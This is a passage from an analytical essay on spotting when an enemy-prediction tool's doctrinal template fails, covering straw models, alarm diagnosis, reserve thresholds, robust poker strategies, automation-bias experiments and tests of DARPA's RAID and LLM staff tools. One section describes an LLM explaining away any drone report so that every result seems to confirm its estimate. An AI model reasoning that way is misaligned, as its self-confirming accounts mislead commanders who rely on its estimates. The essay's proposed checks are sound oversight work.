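*Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) deals with an opponent who learns each time a strategy is used against it. Past wins then overstate the chance of winning again, so the player may need to abstain if no strategy still meets a required chance of success. An indicator can become less reliable in the same way. If the division has attacked bridging trucks in the quarry three times, its record of detecting crossings there is excellent, but the brigade has had three chances to notice that the quarry is being watched. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that each side's behaviour also depends on its guess about the other's guesses, so the observations never come from one stable pattern.

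### Signs and rival models fixed in advance

Most of the division's indicators distinguish one doctrinal course from another. The staff can also write down signs that would be unlikely under every listed course. For the 4th Brigade, these might include boats under nets near the marsh, engineers marking paths through it, or ammunition moving forward while the bridging trucks stay 30 kilometres back. In the earlier example, a drone would see activity in the marsh one time in fifty under each of the three listed courses, so a confirmed sighting would be evidence against all three.

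A single sign that the enemy has departed from its doctrine is strong evidence only if the list of signs is short. If each of ten independent signs has a 2 per cent chance of appearing when the enemy follows its doctrine, the chance of seeing at least one is 18 per cent.

*Conflict and Surprise* (Laskey, 2013; originally from 1991) proposes comparing the main model with a simple "straw model". Nobody has to believe the straw model; its only purpose is to show that the main model may be inadequate. *On the Detection of Conflicts in Diagnostic Bayesian Networks Using Abstraction* (2013) uses Laskey's theorem that a rival model fixed in advance is unlikely to fit the data much better than a correct model. If the main model is correct, the chance that the rival fits 20 times better is at most one in 20.

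The simplest straw model treats all pieces of evidence as unrelated. In the invented figures for the staff-college exercise, the two leading courses are equally likely, and troop movements to the east and bridging equipment on the other route each have an overall probability of 50 per cent. If these signs were unrelated, both would appear 25 per cent of the time, but under the two listed courses they appear together only 16 per cent of the time. The pair fits neither course well, as would happen in a dual-axis attack.

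This is still a mild warning, because a conflict that large would arise 32 per cent of the time in this example even with a complete list. Laskey gives another case in which the measure signals some conflict more than half the time even though the model is correct, so only large values should trigger a search for a new course.

The staff can also run two models, one built from the brigade's manual and the other from its record of following the bridging rule in six crossings out of ten. After one night with an empty quarry, their probabilities of an attack differ by only ten percentage points. After three empty nights, the manual-based model gives about 0.5 per cent and the other gives 15 per cent, assuming the brigade either follows the rule or ignores it for the whole operation. The staff can see from this gap, before any test has produced a rejection, that their estimate now depends on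 the bridging rule, but they can't tell from it which model is right.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence, particularly if they share sources. Two LLMs from different companies may have learned about the brigade from the same articles. The staff would do better to separate the evidence, for example by withholding the manual from one model and the combat record from the other.

### Finding the cause of an alarm

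An alarm shows that the reports and the predictions disagree, but it doesn't identify the cause. Laskey's example is a threat-assessment system whose radar shows "ghost targets" created by electronic interference. If the system has no model of the interference, it will treat the ghosts as real aircraft, and the alarm could go off even if its model of how the enemy fights is accurate.

*A Probabilistic Reasoning Environment* (2013) suggests looking for the assumption or input that contributes most to the conflict. The staff can do this by removing one item at a time and recalculating. If the surprise disappears without the reports from one drone, they should inspect the drone. If it disappears without the bridging rule, the brigade may have stopped following that rule. Each result can have more than one cause, so the staff need to check each explanation separately.

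| Possible cause | What would support it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor error | The surprise comes from one sensor, operator or type of weather | Look at the same place with a different kind of sensor |
| Deception | Cheap, visible signs appear without the expensive preparations | Look for fuel, ammunition and headquarters moving to match |
| Reaction to friendly moves | The surprise follows the division's own actions | Compare reports after friendly moves with the rest |
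| Real departure | The surprise persists through all the other checks | Add a new course and score the earlier reports against it |

Sensor error is usually the easiest explanation to test. In the traffic example, an image classifier that wrongly reported heavy traffic on 29 per cent of quiet passes would explain the whole surplus without any change in the brigade. The staff can check the classifier by flying the drone over a road where they already know the traffic. A patrol counting vehicles beside the river road would be even better, because its count doesn't depend on the classifier.

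Deception is harder to rule out, since the enemy can adapt the decoy to the check. Besides signs that are hard to fake, the staff can look for ones that the enemy wouldn't expect the division to observe. Automated tools offer limited help. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) reports high accuracy in simulations but acknowledges that its method does not explicitly model deceptive behaviour. The method with seven intentions includes "feint" among its possible answers, but it depends on expert labels, so it learns what those experts expect a feint to look like. In tests of the American programme RAID, the software detected four of nine feints. An enemy could also set off the alarm on purpose to make the staff abandon a correct estimate.

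To look for reactions, the staff need to keep a dated log of their own moves alongside the enemy reports. Suppose eight of the 20 traffic reports came on nights after the division had shifted its artillery, and seven of those showed heavy traffic. Only three of the other 12 did, which is close to the 30 per cent that A predicts. The brigade would seem to be responding to the artillery moves. Whether this is a mismatch depends on the template. If the brigade's doctrine prescribes such a response, the tool should have made its prediction conditional on the division's moves.

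Deliberately varying friendly actions can strengthen the comparison. Random actions helped Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test because they brought out more of the opponent's behaviour. Commanders will not move a brigade at random to improve a statistical test, but the staff can randomise minor choices, such as the timing of drone flights or which of two empty positions gets a camouflage net.

The brigade's drive north should pass all these checks. A patrol would confirm the traffic, the movement would continue regardless of the division's actions, and fuel and headquarters would be travelling with the tanks. The staff would then add the drive as a new course of action. They would still need new reports to confirm it, because a course invented to fit 20 reports will fit those 20 well.

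### What monitoring will miss

Even a sound test often fails to reject a wrong template when reports are scarce. If the true rate of heavy traffic is 50 per cent and the staff run one planned test at the 5 per cent level, they will reject A in 38 per cent of cases with ten reports, 59 per cent with 20 and 79 per cent with 40. The absence of an alarm after ten reports is therefore very weak evidence that the enemy is following its doctrine.

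Dependent reports cause the opposite problem. If the 20 reports came from four drone flights, and two of the flights saw heavy traffic, the p-value under A is 35 per cent instead of 4.8 per cent. The running alarm can fail even more badly, because five reports of the same convoy from one flight add 15 points, enough to reach three of the four thresholds in the table. The methods of Shin and colleagues tolerate some dependence, but they require the prediction to hold for each report given the earlier ones, and duplicates break that condition. The staff should merge reports from the same flight before scoring them.

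Statistics are even less useful against an enemy who follows doctrine until the decisive moment. The 4th Brigade could park its artillery, lay its mines and move its fuel exactly as the manual prescribes, then send its infantry into the marsh. Every log score before the crossing would be normal, and the staff would trust the template more than they did at the start. They could still detect the preparations if the crossing needs boats, guides and rehearsals. If a departure from doctrine needs no preparation, such as a commander's decision to hold back his reserve, there may be nothing to detect until it happens.

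An LLM adds a further difficulty because it can plausibly explain almost any report after reading it. If the tool considers an attack most likely and the quarry is empty, it can attribute this to good camouflage. If the trucks then appear, it can count them as confirmation. Both explanations may be reasonable, but the reports cannot test the estimate if the tool can use either result to support it. In the staff-college exercise, Claude judged each report only after seeing it.

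To prevent this, the staff should require the LLM to assign a probability to each possible report before the drone takes off, and software outside the LLM should store these probabilities and calculate the log score. If the LLM estimated a 20 per cent chance of an empty quarry assuming an attack, that figure must not change after the drone finds the quarry empty. The LLM can still propose camouflage as an explanation, but the staff should treat this as a new hypothesis and test it on the next flight, perhaps with a thermal camera that could detect trucks under nets.

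## Planning when the estimate may be wrong

When an alarm indicates that the estimate may be wrong, the staff rarely know why, and the division has to position its reserve while they look for the reason. The best position depends on how likely the estimate is to be right and how much harm each possible mistake would do.

### When to hold the reserve

Suppose the tool expects the brigade on axis A, the route through the southern crossing. If the division commits its reserve there, it loses 10 units if the brigade comes that way and 60 if it doesn't. Holding the reserve at a central crossroads costs 25 either way. (The costs are invented; a unit could be a vehicle lost.) If *p* is the probability that the brigade comes on A, committing costs on average:

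10*p* + 60(1 − *p*) = 60 − 50*p*

This is less than 25 only if *p* is above 70 per cent.

An estimate of 99.98 per cent easily passes that threshold, but only if the estimate is valid, meaning that the enemy's real plan is on the tool's list and the indicators mean what the tool assumes. If the brigade does not come on A when the estimate is invalid, the reserve is the better choice once the chance of an invalid estimate exceeds 30 per cent, however high the tool's estimate is.

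The 30 per cent limit assumes that the brigade won't come on A if the estimate is invalid. It might still do so for reasons the tool doesn't model, and if it did in a third of those cases, the limit would rise to 45 per cent. The limit also relies on the flat cost of 25, which assumes that the reserve can reach either axis in time. If the reserve arrives late when the brigade comes elsewhere, so that holding it costs 45 in that case, committing is right whenever *p* is above 50 per cent.

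In the staff's records, the brigade broke the bridging rule in four of ten earlier crossings. If it also left the expected axis in all four, the chance of an invalid estimate is 40 per cent and the division should hold its reserve. But the interval around that rate runs from 17 to 69 per cent, so committing the reserve could still be right.

An alarm can change the decision before anyone knows what caused it. Suppose the staff initially put the chance that the estimate is invalid at 20 per cent, which is low enough to favour committing. A single planned test on 20 traffic reports would detect the drive north 59 per cent of the time and give a false alarm about 5 per cent of the time. If that detection rate is typical for the departures from doctrine that the staff fear, an alarm raises the chance that the estimate is invalid to about 75 per cent, and no alarm lowers it to about 10 per cent.

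Holding the reserve can also lead to greater losses. If the brigade comes on A in nine operations out of ten, committing the reserve every time results in a total of 150 units of loss, while holding it every time results in 250.

### Leaving room for other plans

The staff can also include their doubt in the estimate by reserving an explicit share of probability for behaviour outside the hypothesis set, called the unmodelled option. To update that share, they have to decide how likely each report would be under a plan they can't describe. In the traffic example, they might give the unmodelled option 5 per cent, assume that heavy and light traffic are equally likely under it, and split the remaining probability evenly between attack and defence.

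After ten heavy reports in 20, the tool gives an attack a probability of 62 per cent and the unmodelled option 38 per cent. Without the unmodelled option, the attack had 99.98 per cent. If the attack would come on axis A, the division should now hold its reserve. Including the option changes the estimate little when the template is right. With six heavy reports in 20, exactly what the attack template predicts, the probability of an attack is 94 per cent instead of 96.

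An unmodelled option has no template or indicators, so the 38 per cent does not help staff decide where to send a drone. The option also works only if the unlisted plan produces unusual reports, because a plan that caused heavy traffic in 30 per cent of reports would look just like the attack. Staff who use this option should not allow for the same doubt again when they decide about the reserve.

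Adding named courses to the hypothesis set gives planners specific places to search with drones, as adding the boat crossing did with the marsh. But each added course needs a template, indicators and time on the collection plan, and it lowers the probability of the others. Ten extra courses at 3 per cent each leave only 70 per cent for the original list, so at the outset no course on that list could be likely enough to justify committing the reserve.

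LLMs let staffs draft additional enemy courses of action with little effort. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026) reports that planners at U.S. Forces Japan used Claude Sonnet and other models to describe their command's mission in several ways. Each description organised the tasks neatly but failed in a different place, usually by favouring one of the command's roles over another. Denzel recommends showing commanders several such descriptions along with the point where each fails. A staff could do the same with enemy courses of action, identifying the reports that each one can't explain.

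Five courses of action built from one template may still be much the same plan. *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sookermany and Slensvik, 2026) reports that student teams using standard procedures in exercises at the Norwegian staff college often converged quickly on similar courses of action. Some teams that spent longer on questions such as how the adversary's leaders understood risk reached markedly different conclusions. This account comes from Sookermany and Slensvik's own teaching, gives no counts, and doesn't show that those conclusions were better.

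### Rebuilding the model from recent behaviour

If the staff respond to an alarm by replacing the manual with a model of the brigade's recent behaviour, the new model may be overfitted to temporary conditions. Suppose the brigade has made three crossings in the past month, two of them by boat. The model would put the chance of a boat crossing at 67 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval for two cases in three runs from 21 to 94 per cent. The brigade may also have used boats because the river was in flood or its bridging trucks were under repair, and the model could fail once those conditions change.

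A compromise is to keep the older crossings but give them less weight. If each of the ten earlier crossings counts half, together they equal five crossings, two of which broke the bridging rule. Adding the three recent crossings makes four departures in eight, or 50 per cent. The weight of one half is a judgement about how quickly this enemy changes.

An adversary can also use its recent behaviour to mislead. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes an opponent who plays one way at first, waits for the other player to adapt, and then exploits the adaptation. Similarly, the brigade could make two small crossings by boat to draw the reserve to the marsh, then bring its bridges up to the southern crossing.

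### A partly trusted model

A staff could ignore the estimate and plan only for the worst the enemy can do. Committing the reserve can lead to a loss of 60, and holding it never leads to a loss of more than 25, so this staff would always hold. It would hold even if the brigade were 95 per cent likely to come on A, when the average loss from committing is 12.5.

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) presents a compromise between trusting a model of the opponent and ignoring it. In its example, the designer of a poker program has released a new version. A player who has studied the old version might expect the new one to play 75 per cent of hands the same way, and want protection against whatever it does in the other 25 per cent.

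The method, called the restricted Nash response, adds a hidden coin toss to the start of each hand. With probability *p*, the opponent has to follow the model. Otherwise, it plays whatever legal strategy hurts the player most. The player doesn't see the toss, so it needs one strategy that does well against this mixture. A computer finds this strategy by solving the modified game for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own.

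When *p* is 1, the result is a best response, which wins as much as possible against the model. When *p* is 0, it is an ordinary equilibrium strategy that does not use the model. Johanson and colleagues proved that, for values in between, no strategy with the same limit on its worst-case loss does better against the model.

They tested this in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. To model an opponent, they counted its choices over about 5 million hands, though 1 million gave reasonable results. In situations where they had never seen the opponent act, they assumed it would match the bet. They chose *p* for each opponent so that the worst-case loss was about 100 millibets (thousandths of the basic bet) a hand, compared with 750 for a player who folds every hand.

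The table shows winnings in millibets per hand for strategies built on models of two programs, PsOpti4 and the much weaker A60. The last column gives the average of the published results against the other seven programs.

| Modelled program | Strategy | Against that program | Against the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | Best response | 137 | −167 |
| PsOpti4 | Restricted Nash response | 85 | 37 |
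| PsOpti4 | Equilibrium, no model | 36 | 59 |
| A60 | Best response | 2,170 | −472 |
| A60 | Restricted Nash response | 582 | 7 |
| A60 | Equilibrium, no model | 93 | 51 |

Each best response won the most against the opponent it was designed to beat but lost heavily to the others. The restricted responses won less against their intended opponents but stayed slightly ahead against the others, though the equilibrium strategy did better against those. Even a small error in the opponent model hurt a best response. Two of the programs differed only in how long their designers had run the same calculation, yet the best response to one won about 30 per cent less against the other than the correct best response did. For the restricted responses, the same error reduced winnings by about 5 per cent.

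Johanson and colleagues also built two adaptive players, each switching among four ready-made strategies, and tested them against two competition programs that neither player had a model of. The player using restricted responses won more against these programs than the equilibrium strategy did, while the one using best responses did poorly.

The reserve decision is a small example of the same method. If the division commits its reserve to A, an enemy brigade that knows this and can choose freely will go elsewhere. The 30 per cent limit assumes such an enemy, so it is suitable when the enemy can see where the reserve is but too cautious when he can't.

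The computer can consider every move open to a poker opponent because the rules define them all, but a battle has no such rules. If nobody has put the marsh crossing into the division's model, an enemy who "plays freely" in the calculation can't use it. The restricted response therefore protects against wrong probabilities for listed moves but not against a missing move. Poker also has exact stakes, and one player's loss is the other's gain, whereas a brigade may accept heavy losses for a bridge that the division hardly values.

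The winnings are also averages over many thousands of hands, whereas a division may get only one battle. Later research has still mostly used games. For example, *StratFormer* (2026), a method for modelling opponents, uses a poker game with six cards.

### Whether to plan on a prediction at all

The article in The Cove argues that planners should stop shaping plans around a predicted enemy action. It warns that staffs can mistake evidence that fits their expectations for knowledge of the enemy's intent, and that past behaviour does not guarantee future behaviour. Denzel partly agrees. In his view, campaign planning relies on reasoning about causes under uncertainty, and no model can supply a correct answer in advance.

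The Cove's replacement is "expectation analysis", in which planners ask what the enemy can do, what it wants to do, and how the environment affects both. They then tell the commander what they think the enemy will do and why, and test this in a wargame. This is still a prediction, but it is broader, and the planners openly present it as their opinion. The article limits the enemy to four courses (attack, defend, harden or avoid) and leaves the tactics open. "The brigade will attack" is more likely to be right than "the brigade will bridge the river at the southern crossing", but it doesn't help the commander decide where to put the reserve.

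Under the U.S. Army's procedure, staffs still plan against the enemy's most likely course of action, and some prediction seems unavoidable. Even a commander who holds a reserve has to choose a crossroads by judging where the brigade could arrive and how soon. Sookermany and Slensvik defend shared planning frameworks for a different reason. They argue that staffs without them tend to become confused rather than creative, but they also want officers to ask whether the template fits the problem before filling it in.

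As The Cove rightly argues, a plan shouldn't depend on knowing the enemy's choice. The axis A decision requires only a probability above 70 per cent that the staff can defend, and a plan that names such a threshold can use a prediction without relying on it completely. Homeland Security Newswire's *Untying the Ooda Loop* warns that commands are instead moving towards a "predict-act" process, in which the algorithm's confidence score drives the action. A command using that process would commit its reserve at 99.98 per cent without checking what the tool had left off its list.

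### Whether people override wrong advice

None of these precautions helps if the staff follow the tool regardless. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it despite evidence that it is good. Both have contributed to deaths. According to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), errors in the Patriot missile system's automated identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people in 2003, and the crews' habit of relying on automated settings made the accidents more likely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) recounts how the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner in 1988 and shot it down.

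Horowitz and Kahn ran an early large experiment on the problem in 2022, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An algorithm or a human analyst then gave them advice, which was sometimes wrong, and they could change their answer. The predicted chance of switching after the algorithm's advice was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with some, and 16 per cent among those with the most.

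In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. Those rates include trials in which the advice was right. For wrong advice alone, Kahn and colleagues found rates of about 8 and 18 per cent after adjusting for other differences.

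Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure looks too high. The algorithm was right in only about half the trials, so the cadets would have had to reject correct advice almost nine times in ten. The count may include trials in which a cadet's first answer was already right and needed no change.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the description said that the adviser, human or AI, had undergone "extensive testing and training". Switching more often is sensible if the tests resemble the task. But if the tests used only enemies who followed their doctrine, the same description would make a staff more likely to believe the tool when an enemy departs from its doctrine.

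*Black Box Warfare* (2026), which tested a replica of a military targeting system on 2,015 serving Israeli personnel, also found aversion. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike could cause high collateral damage, and explanations reduced this distrust. Explanations might help less when the enemy departs from its doctrine, because its own manual can then support a wrong estimate. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites figures from other research in which people accepted 60 to 80 per cent of automated recommendations even when these were demonstrably wrong. These figures are much worse than the West Point results, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on the task.

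The cadets could check the algorithm by looking at the aircraft's wings and tail, but planners have no such easy way to check an enemy estimate. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes the nearest evidence, a wargame at the U.S. Army War College in July 2025. Staff officers asked Donovan, a planning tool running OpenAI's GPT-4o, for a plan, and it produced one that ignored resource limits. The players noticed the flaw after 30 minutes, but one still deferred to the tool: "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

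To override an estimate, a commander also needs to know of an alternative. According to a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, commanders with ordinary automation bias can see the other options but give them too little weight, whereas an AI-enabled process can remove options before commanders know there was a choice. Wilcox and Metcalf saw something similar in another exercise, where student strategists planned a response to a Chinese cyber-attack and neither they nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan. The aircraft experiments could not detect such omissions because every participant chose between the same two answers.

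A confident estimate may also discourage people from looking for what it misses. In an online fact-checking experiment with civilians, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight but also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy they found was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. This works if the AI is more accurate when it is more confident. In the traffic example, the tool was most confident about an attack that nobody had planned, so under the same policy the staff would review other predictions instead of that one.

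Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think about a problem before giving it to the AI. The intelligence section could write its own list of enemy courses of action, then compare it with the tool's. This might take a brigade staff an hour of the time the tool was supposed to save. The commander's copy should show the unmodelled option in its own row, beside the 70 per cent threshold for committing the reserve.

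## What published tests of these tools have measured

A commander who will commit the reserve only at a 70 per cent probability will want to know how often a tool's predictions have come true. To measure this, testers have to record each prediction, let an opponent act freely, and compare the prediction with what the opponent did. The U.S. Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) did this in 2005 in its Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID) programme. The software is two decades old, but RAID tested enemy prediction more directly than several trials of newer tools in 2025 and 2026, which measured speed, the quality of friendly plans or agreement with a human staff.

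### How RAID predicted the enemy

DARPA limited RAID to a narrow problem, an infantry company fighting insurgents in a city. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes the software and its first two experiments. Kott managed the programme for DARPA and Ownby worked for a contractor, so both had an interest in its success.

The software's Adversarial Reasoning Module used two methods to predict what each enemy team would do. The first was a Bayesian belief network, a set of linked probabilities that connected a team's actions to its emotions, goals and desires and included cultural and doctrinal preferences. As a team moved, the module updated its estimate of the team's state of mind to fit the movements, then ran many simulations of what the team might do next.

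The second way treated the battle as a game. A method called Linguistic Geometry used a few general rules to narrow the search through possible moves and countermoves, then predicted where each enemy team would go and where firefights would break out. The predictions required assuming sensible friendly moves, which RAID also recommended to the commander.

A separate Deception Reasoning Module looked for feints, decoys and hidden units. Among other things, it compared what the enemy would give up to attempt a deception with what it would gain if the deception worked.

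Doctrine had only a limited role in the software's predictions. *DARPA's Raiding the (Enemy's) Mind* (Kott, 2008) reproduces DARPA's funding criteria, which focused the first phase on the enemy's most dangerous actions. The criteria left likely actions, which depend more on the enemy's culture, to the second phase, so DARPA did not use accuracy to decide whether the first phase had passed. A good result in 2005 would mainly show that the software could anticipate an opponent who was trying to win. It would be weaker evidence about a tool that predicts the enemy from a doctrine manual.

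### The paired games of 2005

Each test consisted of two games, which the same friendly commander played several days apart with the same mission and starting positions. He had RAID in one game and four experienced assistants in the other, two for operations and two for intelligence. Sometimes the game with the human staff came first. The organisers discarded a few pairs of games because something had contaminated the comparison.

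The friendly side had 18 four-person teams and five armoured vehicles, and the enemy had 20 three-person teams with rifles and rocket launchers. They fought for about two hours in a simulated square kilometre of city. Every 15 minutes the organisers paused the battle and gave the commander new predictions for the next half hour.

Five experienced wargamers formed the red cell, the team that plays the enemy. They controlled the insurgents and could move them anywhere and use any tactics. Nobody told them whether they were facing RAID or the human staff, and in interviews afterwards they could not tell. Their freedom makes the test valuable because the predictions had to match choices that neither the software's developers nor the friendly commander controlled.

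| Measure | RAID | Human staff |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with the higher battle score, both experiments | 11 of 18 | At most 7 of 18 |
| Average battle score, second experiment (nine pairs) | 75.5 | 72.3 |
| Average error in predicted enemy positions | About half the staff's | About twice RAID's |
| Feints detected | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

Ownby and Kott call this statistically significant evidence that RAID predicted at least as well as the staff, but the battle scores are weaker evidence than that suggests. If each side were equally likely to win each pair, RAID would still win 11 or more of 18 about 24 per cent of the time. For the second experiment, Ownby and Kott give a significance of 81 per cent, which probably means that a gap of at least 3.2 points would arise by chance about 19 per cent of the time. Researchers usually want 5 per cent or less.

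The experiment was too small to settle the matter. The standard deviation was 10 points. If that figure describes the differences within pairs, and RAID's true advantage was 3.2 points, the organisers would have needed nearly 80 pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that advantage at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

The battle score also depended on both RAID's predictions and its advice. Commanders had to follow RAID's general recommendations, deviating only when necessary, so a good plan could have raised the score even if the prediction behind it was poor.

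The position errors are better evidence about prediction. In some games RAID predicted the movements of 19 of the 20 enemy teams to within one building. But these were short-range forecasts of people on foot, and both RAID and the staff became more accurate as the battle went on and the enemy's destinations became clearer. A division estimating what a brigade will do in three days doesn't have comparable information.

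RAID also identified demoralised or unenthusiastic enemy teams 10 to 15 minutes before the staff did. During one mission it labelled a team on the friendly flank "cowardly". The commander left the flank as it was and kept advancing, and the team never attacked. But the organisers had told certain teams which emotions to act out, and RAID's model presumably already included those emotions. The test therefore measured whether RAID could pick the right emotion from those in its model, not how it would perform against an enemy whose motives the model lacked.

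The games were a limited test of doctrine mismatch because both sides could see the location, strength and movement of every unit. Any infantry heading for an unexpected crossing would have appeared on RAID's map as soon as they moved. An incorrect prediction also couldn't send drones to the wrong place, so the games could not reproduce the collection loop that kept the division's drones over the quarry.

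Second, the red cell had trained in the typical tactics of urban insurgents. Its members could depart from those tactics, but the organisers never varied how far they did so. If the red cell had followed the usual tactics in half the games and avoided them in the other half, the difference in RAID's error would have measured its sensitivity to such departures. Instead, the averages cover whatever mix of tactics the players chose.

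### What RAID's later phases reported

*Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* (Kott and Milks, 2016) describes later experimental games in which the friendly side started with information on only 20 to 25 per cent of the enemy, instead of complete information. The red cell now consisted of five or six retired officers, who played an innovative opponent meant to be hard to anticipate. They used concealment, ambushes, remote-controlled bombs and civilian spies.

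To measure accuracy, the researchers drew a circle around each estimated enemy position, then enlarged the circles until they contained half of the enemy's actual positions. A smaller radius meant a better estimate. The radius was 76 metres or less in 60 per cent of RAID's estimates and 115 metres or less in 60 per cent of the staff's. It was 50 metres or less in 34 per cent of RAID's estimates and 10 per cent of the staff's.

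These figures measure how well the tool estimated where the enemy was at the time, not what he would do next. The measure also leaves out the half of the enemy that the estimate located worst. An estimate that placed ten of 20 enemy teams close to their true positions could therefore score very well even if the other ten were gathering on the far side of the city. Kott and Milks acknowledge that a cut-off of 60 per cent instead of 50 could have led to very different conclusions.

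Kott and Milks also argue for a particular standard of success. The obvious standard is absolute. If *S* is the true situation and *S*′ is the tool's estimate, the error |*S* − *S*′| should stay below some acceptable limit *δ* with at least a chosen probability *θ*:

P(|*S* − *S*′| < *δ*) > *θ*

Their alternative compares the tool with a human staff, whose estimate is *S*″:

P(|*S* − *S*′| < |*S* − *S*″|) > *θ*

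They prefer to compare the tool with a staff that receives the same reports, because this removes most of the variation caused by the enemy's skill at deception. Without the comparison, the same tool could pass against a clumsy opponent and fail against a clever one.

That makes sense for a programme manager choosing between two versions of the software, but it leaves out what a commander worried about doctrine mismatch needs to know. If an enemy who abandoned his usual methods raised the tool's error from 76 metres to 400 and the staff's from 115 to 450, the tool would still pass the second standard, even though neither estimate would be much use in a street battle.

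Kott, Buchler and Schaefer (2015) report in *Kinetic and Cyber* that staff members in the RAID experiments often applied a pattern or doctrine they had learned earlier and then discounted evidence against it. When the red cell innovated quickly, this often led to "gross errors". RAID had the same information as the staff and lacked their experience, but its average error was significantly lower.

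The comparison does not show that software resists doctrine mismatch better than people do. Kott and colleagues do not give separate errors for games with and without enemy innovation, so RAID's own error may also have risen sharply when the enemy innovated. RAID also relied heavily on searching for effective moves. An LLM that has learned from manuals and military history may behave more like the staff, starting with the familiar pattern and explaining away the exceptions.

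The findings also suggest that a human staff can be easy to beat. Colonel Joe Moore, who commanded the opposing force at the National Training Center from 2001 to 2005 and later advised RAID, says in Kott's 2008 article that visiting units "can rarely predict" the opposing force's positions or intent. In another DARPA programme, Kott and colleagues found that commanders given large amounts of sensor data assessed the available information correctly only about 60 per cent of the time. In the RAID games, staffs that collaborated more produced less accurate estimates. Kott and colleagues suggest that discussion used up attention, but difficult games may also have caused both the extra discussion and the errors.

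Kott's article, first published in late 2007, describes the later results more cautiously than the 2006 paper. It calls RAID's predictions, which by then covered events between ten minutes and two hours ahead, "comparable" to the staff's and occasionally much more accurate. It also describes a trial with soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, in August 2007. A company commander used RAID from a command vehicle while his battalion's staff used it at headquarters, and it answered dozens of requests during a typical mission. The soldiers gave encouraging feedback and suggested new features. Kott gives no accuracy figures for the trial, so it shows that RAID could run on Army systems in the field but not whether its predictions were right.

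The Army planned to add RAID to its main intelligence system. A related product, LG-RAID, later became a training simulation. Eifert, Stevens and colleagues, including people from the company that developed the game-search method, studied it in that role. The enemy in a training simulation has to give soldiers useful practice, which is easier than predicting a real opponent.

### Agreement with a human staff

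More recent experiments at military colleges have used LLMs, but none had an enemy who then acted. In one experiment at the U.S. Army's Command and General Staff College, instructor Thad Weist and student Skyler Kepley compared 14 students working mostly by hand with two who built AI agents, which are LLMs with assigned roles, documents and instructions (*Enhancing Mission Analysis*, Small Wars Journal, 2026).

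The two students used four agents on Vantage, a platform from the American company Palantir, for mission analysis, when a staff studies its orders, the terrain and the enemy before developing a plan. The first agent handled the overall analysis. The second received the intelligence annex, the main order and American doctrine, and produced the enemy situation template, the event template and a collection plan. The third combined their work, and the fourth turned it into a briefing without seeing the original documents.

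The larger team took about 5 hours, though its listed times add up to 5.5. The smaller team took 2 hours, including an hour to set up the agents. If everyone worked throughout, the larger team spent at least 70 person-hours and the smaller team spent 4. Even allowing for the maps and rehearsals that only the larger team produced, the smaller team probably used much less labour.

Weist and Kepley then rated the AI briefing for "equivalence" to the human one, with 100 per cent meaning an exact match. They gave it 60 per cent overall and 90 per cent without the slides that depended on graphics. They gave the intelligence part 30 per cent, mainly because the agent could describe maps and diagrams but not draw them. The briefing also lacked some elements, such as risk assessments, because the students had left them out of the agents' instructions.

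The 30 per cent therefore does not measure how well the agent understood the enemy. Better drawing software could raise it to 80 without changing any of the agent's predictions. Weist and Kepley also say that the AI's problem and mission statements were clearer than the students', but the scale gives no credit for a better answer, because 100 per cent means an exact match. If the agent had noticed a crossing that all 14 students missed, the difference would have lowered its score.

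The opposite problem is more serious for enemy estimates. When the staff and the tool both rely on the same doctrine, they can agree closely and both be wrong. Suppose each must predict whether the 4th Brigade will cross a river by bridge or by boat, and each, based on the same manual, predicts a bridge 95 per cent of the time. If their exceptions are unrelated to each other and to what the brigade does, they will agree 90.5 per cent of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), whichever way the brigade crosses.

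| Crossings in which the brigade uses bridges | Agreement between tool and staff | Tool's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 90.5 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 90.5 per cent | 59 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 90.5 per cent | 23 per cent |

Any test in which the enemy never acts lacks the first column of the table, so nobody can tell which row applies.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because at least one of two contradictory predictions must be wrong. If the tool and the staff contradicted each other on 30 crossings out of 100, they would have made at least 30 errors between them. Testers need to compare the predictions one by one to count these contradictions, and the equivalence rating doesn't allow that because it combines them with missing maps and omitted sections.

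*Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes four planning exercises at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College in which a few students could use an LLM. Chapa was a faculty member there and Cantu a graduate. The study used student surveys and the tool supplier's usage records, and did not measure the accuracy of the tool's answers. Students used the tool most during mission analysis. Those who kept using it in later stages rated its answers more highly, perhaps because only the people who found it helpful had continued.

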